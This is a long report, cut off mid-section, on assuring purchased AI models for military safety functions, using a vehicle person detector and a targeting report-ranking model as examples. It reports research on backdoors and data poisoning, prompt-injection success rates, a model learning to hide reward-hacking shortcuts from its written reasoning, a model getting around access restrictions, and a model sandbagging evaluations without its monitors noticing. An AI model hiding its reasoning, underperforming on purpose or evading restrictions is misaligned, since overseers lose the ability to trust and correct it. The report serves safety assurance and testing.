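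Access to the weights is of limited help. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues used the weights of 16 models with known backdoors to try to switch the backdoors off by altering the models' internal activity. Their general method worked no better than random changes. A version based on the trigger did better, but a buyer wouldn't know the trigger. They also counted more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose names indicate that their refusals have been removed, most of them uploaded by individuals. A program that wants a model that rarely refuses should be wary of downloading one.

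The National Academies consider it intractable to test every possible trigger. They recommend making attacks difficult and adding monitors that detect degraded performance. Testers can check these monitors by simulating a backdoor. In Example A, a monitor could compare the detector with a radar and stop the vehicle if they disagree. Example B has no such cross-check unless someone or something else also reads the reports.

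Harmful material that nobody planted is easier to test for. Suppose the training text often described the people of one region as militants, and the model now treats routine reports from that region as threats. The program can write pairs of reports that differ only in the place name and compare how the model ranks them.

### Mistakes in the training process

A model can be poorly trained even when its data is good. Suppose a bug in the vendor's code for Example A discarded every person under 20 pixels tall. Someone who inspected the images would see many distant people, but the detector would not have been trained to find them. An engineer could find the bug by reading the training code. Without the code, testing the detector at several distances would reveal the effect but not the cause.

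A mistake that changes how a language model describes its own work is harder to catch. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of shortcuts, which are ways to score well without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

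Figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), suggest that the model learned to mention shortcuts less often without taking fewer. During training, signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 percent, while its use of words associated with them fell by 61 percent. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the signs tracked the true number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

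In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the reasoning-based penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the affected run. That run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so its figures don't describe a product the military might buy.

A similar mistake in Example B could lead the officers to think they understand a ranking when they don't. Suppose the model has learned to favor long reports. An officer asks why the report about families is 140th, and the model gives a sensible explanation that leaves out length. The program's testers can partly address this by testing behavior instead of explanations, for example by padding a report with irrelevant detail to see whether it moves up the list. But they have to suspect that length affects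 the ranking before they can design that test.

Google could diagnose its mistake because it had the training records and a similar run for comparison. Outsiders can sometimes do this too if a developer publishes intermediate versions of a model. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, released versions from before and after a stage of reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) compared them to check whether that stage had taught the model to please its grader instead of doing the intended task, an effect that Apollo Research and OpenAI had reported elsewhere. This small course project did not find the effect, and it could not have made the comparison with the final weights alone.

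### What full disclosure would leave unsolved

Even if a vendor disclosed everything about a model's training, the program would have to screen the data with software. One person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 1,500 years to read 260 billion tokens.

Anthropic tested how far such screening can be trusted. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told the company's model Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would act against its developers' intentions. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude succeeded when given enough attempts.

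The researchers deliberately gave Claude an advantage by letting it practice against the monitor, and Anthropic has other defenses, so an ordinary attacker would probably have a harder time. Even so, a program can't treat a clean screening result as proof that the data is harmless.

Screening can also fail because the effect of some data depends on what accompanies it. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained only on poisoned examples gave misaligned answers about as often as the untrained model, around 7 percent of the time. When clean examples made up 80 percent of the data, the rate rose to 16 percent if the model was given the instruction that had accompanied the poisoned examples. The experiments used small models and datasets built for the purpose, but a classifier of handwritten digits showed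 a similar effect, so the problem can also occur in vision models. A vendor and a program could each screen their own data, find nothing alarming, and still produce a faulty model by combining the datasets.

Secrecy therefore accounts for most of the problem with contaminated tests and much of the problem with training mistakes, which a vendor's records could often expose. It matters less for military conditions, because even if the program knew every training image, it still wouldn't know the model's miss rate in those conditions. Disclosure would make some planted behavior easier to find but couldn't rule it out.

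Testing makes up for missing training records better in Example A than in the other example. The Army can photograph soldiers on its own track, and everyone will agree on whether the detector found them, so several thousand new images would probably be more useful than the vendor's whole archive. The targeting staff can't stage a war to run a test, and experienced officers may disagree about which thirty reports matter most, so testing is a weaker substitute there and the vendor's records would be more useful.

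Even after full disclosure, neither program could complete the code analysis required at SwCI 1, because no one can yet work out how a model will behave by reading its training data and weights.

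## What evidence vendors can supply and what it proves

Nobody can complete the code analysis for a neural network, so a program has to rely mostly on evidence about how the model behaves and how the vendor built it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written with American defense programs in mind, proposes grouping this evidence under explicit "assurance claims", so that each document supports a particular statement about the system.

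For Example A, a claim might be that the detector misses no more than one in 1,000 people who stand within 30 meters of the vehicle in daylight. For Example B, it might be that a report of civilians in a proposed target appears in the first thirty at least 99 times in 100. Both claims specify a task, the conditions and a rate. Vendors publish a lot about their models, but hardly any of it takes this form.

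### System cards

A system card is a vendor's own report on a model's training, abilities, risks and safeguards. The vendor chooses the tests and usually runs them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on September 3, describes the training data in one sentence, stating that the company used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. Much of the rest concerns jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse), prompt injection, factual errors, and whether the model stays within the limits of its authority.

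OpenAI built many of the tests from cases that earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. In one test, the model met a warning or an access restriction while doing office work. Astra tried to get around it in 19 percent of runs, compared with 64 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol, but an engineer could not use the 19 percent as a failure probability in a fault tree for the targeting staff. OpenAI also cautions that a test with no failures doesn't establish that the model will behave well elsewhere.

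The card may also describe a different product from the one the military uses. OpenAI ran many of its tests on the model without the outer safeguards customers get. That is sensible for studying the model, but the results don't show whether those safeguards would stop reports from reaching the officers in Example B. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of the same model with different safeguards, so a buyer has to check which one produced each result.

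Cards change after publication, too. On September 22, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health test because it had set up the earlier runs incorrectly. A program that relies on a card should keep a dated copy and check for corrections.

A long free-form card can also mislead simply because it contains so much. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) cites an industry expert's criticism that readers of such cards are easily convinced by the evidence in front of them and find it hard to see what is missing.

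### Benchmark results

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers or vendors write benchmarks, and vendors commonly run them on their own models. The results support claims about how models compare on those tasks, though which model scores higher can depend on the scoring rule. On HealthBench, a public test of health answers, GPT-5.5 has a higher raw score than Astra, 58.4 to 56.9. After OpenAI adjusts for answer length, Astra leads 58.3 to 56.5.

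The adjustment is defensible because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy the scoring criteria. A benchmark for Example B would have the same problem. A long summary can mention more reports than a short one, but it takes the officers longer to read. If the program scored summaries only by how many reports they covered, it would probably buy a wordy model.

Benchmarks for vision models are just as hard to translate into safety claims. Many open detectors are trained on COCO, a public collection with about 118,000 training photographs in which people have outlined 80 kinds of everyday object. The usual score, average precision, combines results across all 80 kinds, ten standards for how accurately the detector must place its box, and a range of confidence thresholds. The vehicle in Example A only needs to find people, and it brakes at a single confidence threshold. A detector with an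 average precision of 55 might find far more than 55 percent of people, or do worse than a lower-scoring detector on people lying down.

### Outside evaluations

An outside evaluator has less reason than the vendor to present a model favorably, but the vendor often decides how much access the evaluator gets and which version it tests.

Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attacks on AI systems, tested Astra's resistance to prompt injection. In Example B, an enemy could use prompt injection by planting instructions in a document that the staff later feeds to the model. In OpenAI's internal test, Astra's average resistance to such attacks was 99.79 percent. Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5 percent of the time, down from 27.0 percent for Sol.

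The two results don't conflict, because the attacks and counting methods were different. Even at the 99.79 percent rate, an enemy who planted 300 such documents would have about a 47 percent chance of at least one attack working, if each succeeded or failed independently.

A program could commission an evaluator to measure something closer to its own hazard, such as how often the model leaves out reports of civilians, but evaluators with the right clearances and experience may be hard to find. In Britain, techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* (2026) describes limits on both the supply of and demand for such services.

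### Training-data summaries

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long. It gives sizes only as ranges: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, which is an archive of web pages. In the form's field for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI lists categories of site, such as patent repositories and government resources.

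For images, the summary mentions "natural scenes, objects, people, and diagrams". An engineer cannot tell from this whether the training data included thermal images or soldiers in camouflage. Much of the form covers copyright, website opt-outs and illegal content, so even a more detailed answer might not have helped.

A few facts are still useful to testers. OpenAI collected some of the training data as late as August 6, 2026, so testers should assume that anything published before then may be in it. OpenAI also generated training data with GPT-5.6 and earlier models, so testers have reason to check whether a known weakness in one of those models has reappeared.

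The summary doesn't mention military data or military use. The Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A model on general sale still needs a public summary, which an American program can read. But if the vendor trains a separate version only for the Pentagon, that summary may contain nothing about the extra training.

### Bills of materials and signed statements

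An AI bill of materials lists a model's components, including the base model, datasets and software libraries, and where each came from. The vendor or the main contractor compiles it. Each file may have a hash, a short code computed from its contents that changes if anyone alters the file.

This is good evidence of identity. The Army could confirm that the detector in each vehicle is the same file it tested. If researchers found a backdoor in a popular base model, the Army could quickly check whether its detector was built on that model. The list can't show how well the detector finds people, and it will be incomplete if the vendor doesn't know where its suppliers got their data. A government official told Powell and Oswald that data provenance, meaning where data came from and who has handled it, was the "biggest issue" for third-party AI.

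A signed attestation is a statement for which a company officer takes responsibility, such as the certifications that the Banks–Gillibrand bill would require every 90 days. Signing may make the company check its facts more carefully, and it gives the government someone to hold responsible if the statement is wrong, but it adds no measurements.

Narrow vendor statements are the most useful. If a vendor attests that it collected no training data after March 1, the Army can photograph soldiers in April and be fairly confident that the images are new to the model. The Army learns almost nothing from an attestation that the model is "suitable for defense use", which doesn't specify a use or a failure rate.

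### Access to weights and training records

If the program has the model's weights, it or its evaluator can test the model on the vehicle's own computer. The results support a claim about how often that exact weights file fails under the tested conditions, but not that it is free of backdoors.

A vendor that won't release the weights of a hosted model might agree to freeze one version for testing and run it inside a government network. The staff in Example B could then measure omissions without worrying that the model had changed during the test. They would still have to take the vendor's word that the version they tested was the one they would later use.

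Supervised access to training records means that evaluators search the vendor's data, code and logs while the vendor watches, and take away their findings but not the files. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of an American toolkit for responsible AI, lists "access for model auditing" among the issues to settle with a supplier. Powell and Oswald would accept reports from government site visits as evidence about a supply chain, and suggest that at least one person from the supplier with a security clearance help with sensitive cases.

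If evaluators for Example A searched two million training photographs and found only 40 of people lying down, they would have a strong reason to test that posture heavily. For Example B, they might find that the people who graded the model's practice summaries preferred short ones, which could have taught it to leave things out. These findings support claims about what the training covered and how it worked, but they don't give a failure rate. Evaluators who have a week with an archive of trillions of tokens will also find little that they didn't think to search for.

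### Checking the documents against the two examples

The table compares the Astra system card and training summary with questions a safety engineer might ask. The program in Example A would probably not choose Astra as its detector, but Astra accepts images, so the questions are fair.

| Question | Closest published evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A: Would it notice a soldier lying beside the track? | Tests of whether it responds safely to forbidden requests that include images | How often it misses people in any posture, light or weather |
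| A: Did training cover thermal images of soldiers? | A statement that the images include people and natural scenes | Whether they include thermal cameras, uniforms or camouflage |
| B: How often would a summary omit a report of civilians? | Tests for factual errors, based on conversations that users had flagged | The omission rate, since a summary can leave out the families without containing an error |
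| B: Would it admit that it could not read some reports? | A test with a missing search tool, where Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra | How often it would stay silent about missing reports |
| B: Could text planted in one report change the ranking? | Prompt injection tests by OpenAI and Gray Swan | Whether an attacker could push a particular report down the list |
| Both: Did the vendor test the version the program will use? | A dated card with a log of changes | How the military version and its filters behave |

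The documents are most useful for assessing deliberate attacks, where the published tests at least resemble the hazard, but they don't include the failure rate that either program needs.

An open vision model usually comes with a model card, a shorter document about a single model. According to Powell and Oswald, Hugging Face's widely used template has space for the intended uses, limitations, training settings, datasets and test results. For Example A, a properly completed card could be more useful than the Astra system card. If it identifies COCO as the training data, an engineer can download the photographs and count the people lying down.

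The quality of such a card depends on how honestly and carefully someone filled it in, and the format typically doesn't separate claims from evidence. "Robust in low light" might be based on 5,000 night images or on the developer's general impression. Even with a complete card, the Army would still have to find out how the detector performs after fine-tuning, on the Army's own camera and at its chosen confidence score.

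### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the broadest measure of disclosure, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of transparency. The average was 40 out of 100, a marked fall from the year before, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025).

Part of that fall may come from the scoring. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators, made several others stricter, and scored four companies for the first time. Two of those four, xAI and Midjourney, scored 14 each. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, found that they shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks, or their efforts to reduce them. The xAI score matters here because the Pentagon offers the company's Grok models to its workforce.

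IBM scored 95 on an AI transparency index and was the only company to give outside researchers enough detail to recreate its training data, according to Aigazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops*. If that score is right, the other twelve companies averaged about 35. IBM's score makes it harder for competitors to argue that disclosing much would put a company out of business, though IBM may have less to lose from disclosure.

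The scores need careful interpretation. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, submitted reports on their own models, while the index team prepared the other six. The assessed models, such as Grok 3 and OpenAI's o3, are now old, so the scores are better evidence of a company's habits than of what it publishes about its newest model. The scores also measure openness in general, so a company could gain points for reporting its energy use, which would not help either program.

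### Why vendors test for misuse and withhold the rest

A company with millions of customers has good reasons to test for misuse. If its model helps someone build a weapon, the harm is much the same whichever customer asked, so one set of tests works for all of them. An omission in Example B, however, depends on the staff's reports, its standing instructions and the number of items the officers read. Measuring the omission rate requires realistic reports and an agreed definition of an important one, which the staff has and the vendor usually doesn't, especially if the reports are classified.

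Vendors also use their tests to decide whether a new model is safer than the last. Very hard cases reveal the difference efficiently, because two good models might both score nearly 100 percent on ordinary ones. But a safety engineer needs a sample that resembles actual use, with a realistic share of easy cases.

A vendor that doesn't know how the buyer will use its model therefore has a fair excuse for lacking a military failure rate, but the buyer can describe that use. Powell and Oswald found that suppliers lacked specific guidance on what government customers required. The Army could give a vendor a description of the track, a few hundred sample images and a definition of a miss, and keep the rest of its images for its own testing.

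Powell and Oswald's interviewees cited trade secrecy as one reason for withholding information. This is a persuasive reason to withhold a training recipe that was expensive to develop, but a much less persuasive one for a table of pedestrians the model failed to detect, since the table reveals a weakness but not how to build a rival product.

Legal exposure is a more awkward obstacle to disclosure. A government official told Powell and Oswald that copyright and intellectual property concerns were keeping suppliers from being fully open about their data. A company that lists every book and photograph it used may be giving plaintiffs evidence against it. Supervised access could reduce this risk by letting evaluators count images of soldiers without publishing where they came from. However, the company's lawyers may worry that a court would later demand the evaluators' notes.

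Security is a good reason to keep some details from the public, such as the exact rules of a filter, because attackers could use them. It is a weaker reason to withhold them from cleared government engineers, who need to know whether the filter will remove reports of killings.

### The British approach

British defense and security bodies have written down more of what they expect from suppliers. In their 2024 report for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, Powell and Oswald drew on interviews with 28 people from government, industry and academia to propose a system card that supplier and customer would ideally complete together. Its six parts cover a summary, the mission and legal basis, the supply chain, performance and security, ethics, and plans for review.

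The shared form corrects a basic weakness of vendors' own cards, because the customer sets the headings and can see which ones the supplier left blank. The customer also uses it to ask the supplier to justify each choice of performance measure and to break results down by relevant conditions. Powell and Oswald expected that the customer would usually have to run its own tests as well. If a supplier refused to fill in the supply chain section and no contract required it to, the customer would complete what it could and decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

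The binding policy is the Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Version 1.1, from November 2024, appears to be current, although the ministry undertook to review the document at least every two years. The policy requires the same confidence in AI from outside suppliers as in AI the ministry develops itself. Teams may have to build their own extra testing capacity if a supplier's evidence falls short.

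The ministry requires teams to assure and document the origin of all data used to train and test an AI system, including data from third parties. This requirement is especially hard to meet with commercial models. OpenAI's public summary for Astra provides far less than this. A British program that wanted to use Astra would have to get much more information from OpenAI privately or admit that it didn't comply.

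The ministry allows for such an admission. In a cover note, it describes the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state" and tells teams that can't yet meet a requirement to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. But in some applications, the difficulty of assuring an AI system will present too much risk, and then teams "must not" adopt it. Before anyone reuses an existing model, even a retrained one, the person who owns the risk must be satisfied that they have enough information about its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses. This person is inside the ministry and still has this duty if the vendor declines to answer.

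Implementation of JSP 936 has been slow. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* observes that the directive's requirements for monitoring and continuing assurance have not yet become concrete contract terms. A 2026 review by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, summarized in PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, identified eight areas of difficulty, including how to judge whether evidence is adequate.

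Newer tools may help. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* describes for suppliers the Defence AI Centre's *AI Practitioner's Handbook*, which includes templates for model cards and system cards and calls for evidence about the whole system as well as the model. Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence when supplier guardrails meet operational reality* reports that in March 2026 the centre opened an AI Model Arena, where suppliers can test and demonstrate models against defense use cases. The arena could give vendors some of the knowledge of military tasks they now lack. A program should still hold back some test cases that no supplier has seen.

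### Testing on held-back data

The most direct evidence for either example is a test that the program runs on the delivered model with data it has not shared. The Ministry of Defence separates three sets of data. Developers train the model on the first and use the second to decide when it is good enough, and a separate team verifies the result with the third. The ministry wants teams to collect the verification data separately where possible, and to include cases at and beyond the edge of the system's intended operating conditions.

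The third set matters because choosing among versions by their results on the second can make those results misleading, even if developers don't cheat. Suppose the Army fine-tunes 20 versions of its detector, each with a true miss rate of 2 percent, and tests them all on 300 passes. If their misses are unrelated, there is about a 72 percent chance that at least one version will miss two people or fewer. The Army would pick that version and might report a miss rate of 0.7 percent or less. On a new set of passes, its miss rate would probably be closer to 2 percent.

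The verification team also has to count each pass, rather than each image, as a trial. A camera that takes ten pictures a second during a five-second approach produces 50 images, so 300 passes yield 15,000. But the images from one pass show the same soldier in the same light, and a detector that misses the soldier in one image will often miss them in the next. With no misses, counting images as separate trials would give an upper bound of 0.02 percent, when the 300 passes support only 1 percent. If the vehicle failed to detect the soldier on three of the 300 passes, the upper bound would be about 2.6 percent.

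For Example B, the staff could write several hundred realistic sets of reports, each with one report of civilians in a proposed target, and record how often the model puts that report in the first thirty. The sets should vary in length, wording, and how plainly that report mentions the families. The testers should run each set more than once, but repeats of one set do not count as new sets.

They should also give the same sets to officers who work without the model, because the ministry allows a team to argue that an AI system carries no more risk than the human work it replaces. If the model puts the crucial report in the first thirty 92 percent of the time, and officers working alone find it 70 percent of the time, the team has a strong argument for using the model. The test also gives the program an omission rate of 8 percent to enter in its hazard records, a figure no vendor document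 would have provided.

A language model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without its monitors noticing. Testers had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so the finding gives little reason to expect such behavior in a routine ranking test. Still, the staff can reduce the risk with little effort by making their test sets look like a normal day's work, with the usual instructions, duplicate reports and spelling mistakes.

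## How purchased software is selected and contained

Testing on held-back data can show the Army how often its detector misses people, but it can't show that the detector never does. The program still has to decide whether the model is good enough for the job and what will stop the vehicle when the model is wrong. The main American guidance on both points is Appendix D of the Department of Defense's *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010), which MIL-STD-882E cites for advice on software analysis. The appendix predates the boom in neural networks and deals mostly with products such as operating systems, so a program has to work out which parts apply to a purchased model.

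### The handbook's selection method

A program should first decide whether to use purchased software for a safety-critical function. According to the Department of Defense, buying often looks cheaper because nobody has yet done the usual defense engineering work on the product. Once the program adds the cost of that work, buying may no longer be the best option.

If the program goes ahead, it looks for the product that most closely matches its functional, performance and safety requirements. It then judges the candidate on three measures:

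- Confidence is how sure the evaluators are that the product will do its job in the new system. It depends on how well the product fits, how similar its earlier uses were, what support the vendor offers, and whether the program can get design documents, safety analyses, test results and failure reports.
- Influence is the effect the product could have on hazards. The program lists the safety functions the product would perform, rates each one's control over the hazard, and records the risk of any required analysis it can't do.
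- Complexity is the average of three scores, for safety factors (S), testability (T) and integration with the rest of the system (I).

The program then combines them:

Complexity = (S + T + I) / 3

Measure of success = (Confidence × Influence × Complexity / 125) × 100 percent

Dividing by 125, which is 5 × 5 × 5, implies that each measure goes up to five. The formula makes sense only if a higher score is always better, so a product with little power to cause an accident should score high on influence. The department offers the method as an example, not a requirement.

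A program still has to do all of this work when the vendor doesn't supply design documents. The department treats the missing documents as a reason to analyze the product as thoroughly as possible from the outside.

### Scoring the detector in Example A

Suppose the Army's engineers score the simplest design, in which the detector alone decides when to brake, using invented points. They give it 2 for confidence, because the vendor supplied only a short model card and the detector had mostly been used in photo applications. They give it 1 for influence, because a missed person leads straight to a collision. They give it 2 for complexity, the average of 1 for safety, 2 for testability and 3 for integration. The measure of success is 2 × 1 × 2 / 125, or 3.2 percent.

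The engineers then redesign the vehicle so that it moves only while an independent controller confirms that the path is clear. Influence rises to 3. The safety score also rises to 3, but integration falls to 1 because there are more parts to connect, so complexity stays at 2. The result is 9.6 percent. On these scores, the redesign helps more than switching to a much better documented detector with a confidence score of 4, which would have given only 6.4 percent with the first design.

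The method can help one team compare several detectors, but its percentages are not probabilities that the vehicle will be safe, and nobody should put them in a fault tree. A product that scored 4 out of 5 on everything would get only 51 percent. The method also counts some facts twice, since missing documents can lower both confidence and testability.

The handbook's signs of complexity can badly mislead an engineer judging a neural network. They include the number of lines of code, the number of paths through the software and access to the source code. A detector may have only a few thousand lines of published code and few branches, so it would look simple and open, because the list leaves out its millions of weights. A fairer testability score would depend on how many relevant conditions the program can stage on its track.

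The handbook is more helpful on fine-tuning, where MIL-STD-882E has no clear rule. Once anyone modifies a purchased product, the department considers it developed software, and every requirement for developed software applies. The Army is therefore responsible for the detector's problems from the first round of fine-tuning. A version that the vendor changes remains a commercial product only if the vendor offers the change to the whole market. A language model with fewer refusals that only the Pentagon can buy does not qualify.

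### Credit for earlier use

MIL-STD-882E states that the failure probability of a software function "cannot be based on historical data". This rules out the simplest argument a vendor might make from past use, that its detector has run on a million phones for three years without a serious complaint.

Software failures depend heavily on how people use the software. The same program will very likely show different reliability under different patterns of use, according to the National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015). A brake pad that lasts 10,000 stops on one truck will probably last about as long on a similar truck, but a detector that finds 10,000 shoppers may still miss a soldier wearing a poncho.

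The Department of Defense's standard still requires programs to consider mishap data and lessons from similar systems when they look for hazards. If a mining company reports that its trucks failed to detect kneeling mechanics, the Army should test whether its own system detects kneeling soldiers, even though it can't use the mining company's failure rate as an estimate of its own.

Civil aviation is more permissive. Under DO-178C, the guidance that aviation authorities accept for airborne software, an applicant can claim some credit for a product's service history. The applicant must show that the product was stable and under version control during that period, that users reliably reported its problems, that the earlier use resembles the new one, and that the record is long enough to be meaningful. A report for the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, proposes similar treatment for commercial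 software in reactors. Experience in circumstances like the proposed use would be considered, but only alongside evidence about the product's quality and its safety function, with stricter criteria for more important functions.

The phone detector fails nearly all of aviation's conditions for using a service record as evidence. The Army has fine-tuned the detector, so the record is for a different version of the model. The record also comes from city streets, which don't resemble a supply track. Worst of all, nobody complains when a photo application fails to draw a box around a stranger in the background, so the lack of complaints is almost no evidence of how often the detector misses people.

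A more useful record could come from a mining company that ran the same unmodified detector on its trucks and used a separate sensor to log every encounter with a person. If the detector missed nobody in 30,000 encounters, the record would support a miss rate below about one in 10,000. But miners wear reflective vests and mostly walk on bare ground, so the Army could reasonably give the record some weight for a depot where everyone wears a vest, and almost none for soldiers in tall grass.

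### Rules at NASA and in aviation

The rule in NASA's *Use of Commercial, Government, and Legacy Software* requires a project to verify purchased software to the level it would require of similar software it developed itself. The project must also identify what the software has to do, plan for future support, and periodically check whether defects the vendor reports affect its own use.

For a product such as a commercial operating system, NASA's guidance lets a project test only the features it will use, not every claim the vendor makes. The project should disable the product's other functions or show by analysis and testing that they are safe. It can consider outside certification, such as from the Federal Aviation Administration, but engineers must judge how far the certificate applies to their own mission.

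MIL-STD-882E follows much the same principle, since the required analysis doesn't depend on who wrote the code. The main difference is that a military program can record missing analysis as risk and ask an official to accept it, whereas NASA makes equal verification a condition of using the component.

NASA's comparison is hard to apply to a neural network. If NASA trained its own detector, its engineers would learn no more from reading the weights than a buyer would, so neither team could fully verify the code. But the NASA team would know what its training photographs contained. A buyer who didn't know this would probably have to run more tests to reach the same confidence.

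According to NASA's *COTS Software Safety Considerations*, engineers can analyze safety without source code, though some assume they can't. Most of the analysis that improves a design works from requirements and functions. Engineers usually can't change a purchased product when they find a hazard in it, but they can change the software around it or limit its use. The same page describes a common lapse in which teams analyze a commercial operating system when they select it, but seldom think about it again.

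Ye and Kelly, in *Contract-Based Justification for COTS Component within Safety-Critical Applications*, propose writing a "contract" that states what a particular system needs from a component and what evidence would be good enough. The safety argument is then based on this contract. For Example A, the contract might require the detector to report a standing person at 30 meters within 0.2 seconds, with evidence from 3,000 passes staged by a separate team. Engineers could assess several detectors against the same contract.

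Goforth's *Certification of COTS Software In NASA Human Rated Flight Systems* reports that attempts to put commercial software into NASA's crewed spacecraft have mostly had difficulty meeting the agency's verification requirements. A program that adopted NASA's rule for neural networks would probably reject most models for lethal functions, or give them much less control.

Aviation's rules for machine learning are still being written. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning but leave generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. They would therefore apply to a detector like the one in Example A, but not yet to the language model in Example B. In June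 2026, EASA also released a proposed third issue of its AI concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation. The comment period closed on August 12.

In September 2026, EASA (2026) summarized its approach for aviation directors from Asia and the Pacific. The summary describes no separate route for off-the-shelf models. It states that a model's behavior "cannot be separated from the data and learning process". It also suggests asking applicants how they selected and labeled their datasets, a question that a company using a purchased model usually couldn't answer.

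One EASA idea would suit purchased models, though EASA applies it only to AI tools that aviation organizations use in their work. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. Under this rule, a model that ranks reports for a targeting staff might not need qualification if the staff reads every report, but would need it if the staff reads only the top thirty.

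### Containing the model's errors

The Department of Defense warns in its handbook that a program that simply trusts purchased software is all but certain to face a hazard sooner or later. The handbook therefore describes ways to limit the damage, most of which suit software that crashes, freezes or produces garbled data. A neural network can fail in these ways too, but it more typically gives a wrong answer on time and in the right format.

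A **wrapper** is a layer of ordinary software that checks what enters and leaves the purchased product and blocks anything outside known limits. For the detector, it can reject a black image, a frozen camera feed or a box that lies outside the picture. The detector's most dangerous output is an empty list of people when someone is present, but the wrapper can't reject it because an empty list is correct on most stretches of track.

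A wrapper can do a little more by comparing outputs over time. People don't suddenly disappear, so if the detector finds someone in five images and then loses them, the wrapper can keep the brakes on for a few more seconds. This helps when the detector finds a soldier only intermittently, but not when it never finds them.

In Example B, the wrapper can number the reports and check that every number appears exactly once in the ranking. If 300 reports go in and 299 come out, it can warn the staff. But this check would not catch a complete ranking that puts the families' report in 140th place.

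The handbook also recommends checksums, which, like hashes, show whether data changed in transit. They can confirm that the detector received the image the camera took, but not that its output is correct.

**Removing unused functions.** The handbook uses a Navy program to show why unused functions should be removed. The program left a file editor in its operating system so that maintenance staff could install updates. Sailors discovered the editor and used it to fix problems themselves. One of their fixes also overrode a safety interlock, which could have led to an accidental weapon launch. None occurred, but the department considered the potential "very high".

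Engineers can't cut a function out of a neural network so neatly, because its functions share weights. Retraining a language model so that it can't write poetry might also change how it ranks reports. The program can still remove access to functions, such as by turning off web browsing and not giving officers a box for typing their own questions. The Navy's experience suggests that people will find and use any function the program leaves available.

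A watchdog timer is a separate clock that puts the system into a safe state if software takes too long. It works well when a neural network freezes. If the vehicle is traveling at 5 meters per second and the detector returns no result within 0.2 seconds, the timer can apply the brakes after the vehicle has gone one meter. In Example B, the safe state could be the unsorted list of reports, with a notice that no ranking is available. A timer can't catch a wrong result, such as a missed person, because the detector takes about as long to produce it as a correct one.

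**Designing around the product.** The handbook uses this to mean writing the surrounding software so that it keeps control when the purchased part behaves incorrectly. For a neural network, the most valuable way to do this is to avoid letting the model's output alone determine what the system does. The vehicle in Example A could require positive evidence of a clear path before it moves, instead of moving until the detector reports a person.

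Before anyone recommends striking a building, the targeting staff could use an ordinary database search to find every report that mentions it. If four of the 300 reports do, an officer has time to read all four, however the model ranked them. The search will miss a report that gives the wrong coordinates or uses a local nickname, but these failures have little to do with why the model ranked a report 140th.

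The department warns that extra software can introduce new hazards. For example, a vehicle that stops whenever grass blocks a sensor might strand its load under fire.

In 2007, the National Research Council found that testing is generally not enough to show that software is correct, according to a later National Academies report. The Department of Defense says that engineers sometimes find hazards in closed software by luck and then struggle to reproduce them. It can also be hard to deliberately trigger failures in purchased software without modifying it.

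This last problem is much easier to solve with a model. The Army can disconnect the detector, send the vehicle's computer an empty list of people, and drive the vehicle at a dummy. This tests whether the vehicle's other safeguards work during the detector's worst failure, missing everyone. If the vehicle stops in all 300 runs, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate of those safeguards is about 1 percent in those conditions. The targeting staff can run a similar test by moving a crucial report to the bottom of a practice ranking and checking whether anyone finds it.

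### Counting the interlocks in Example A

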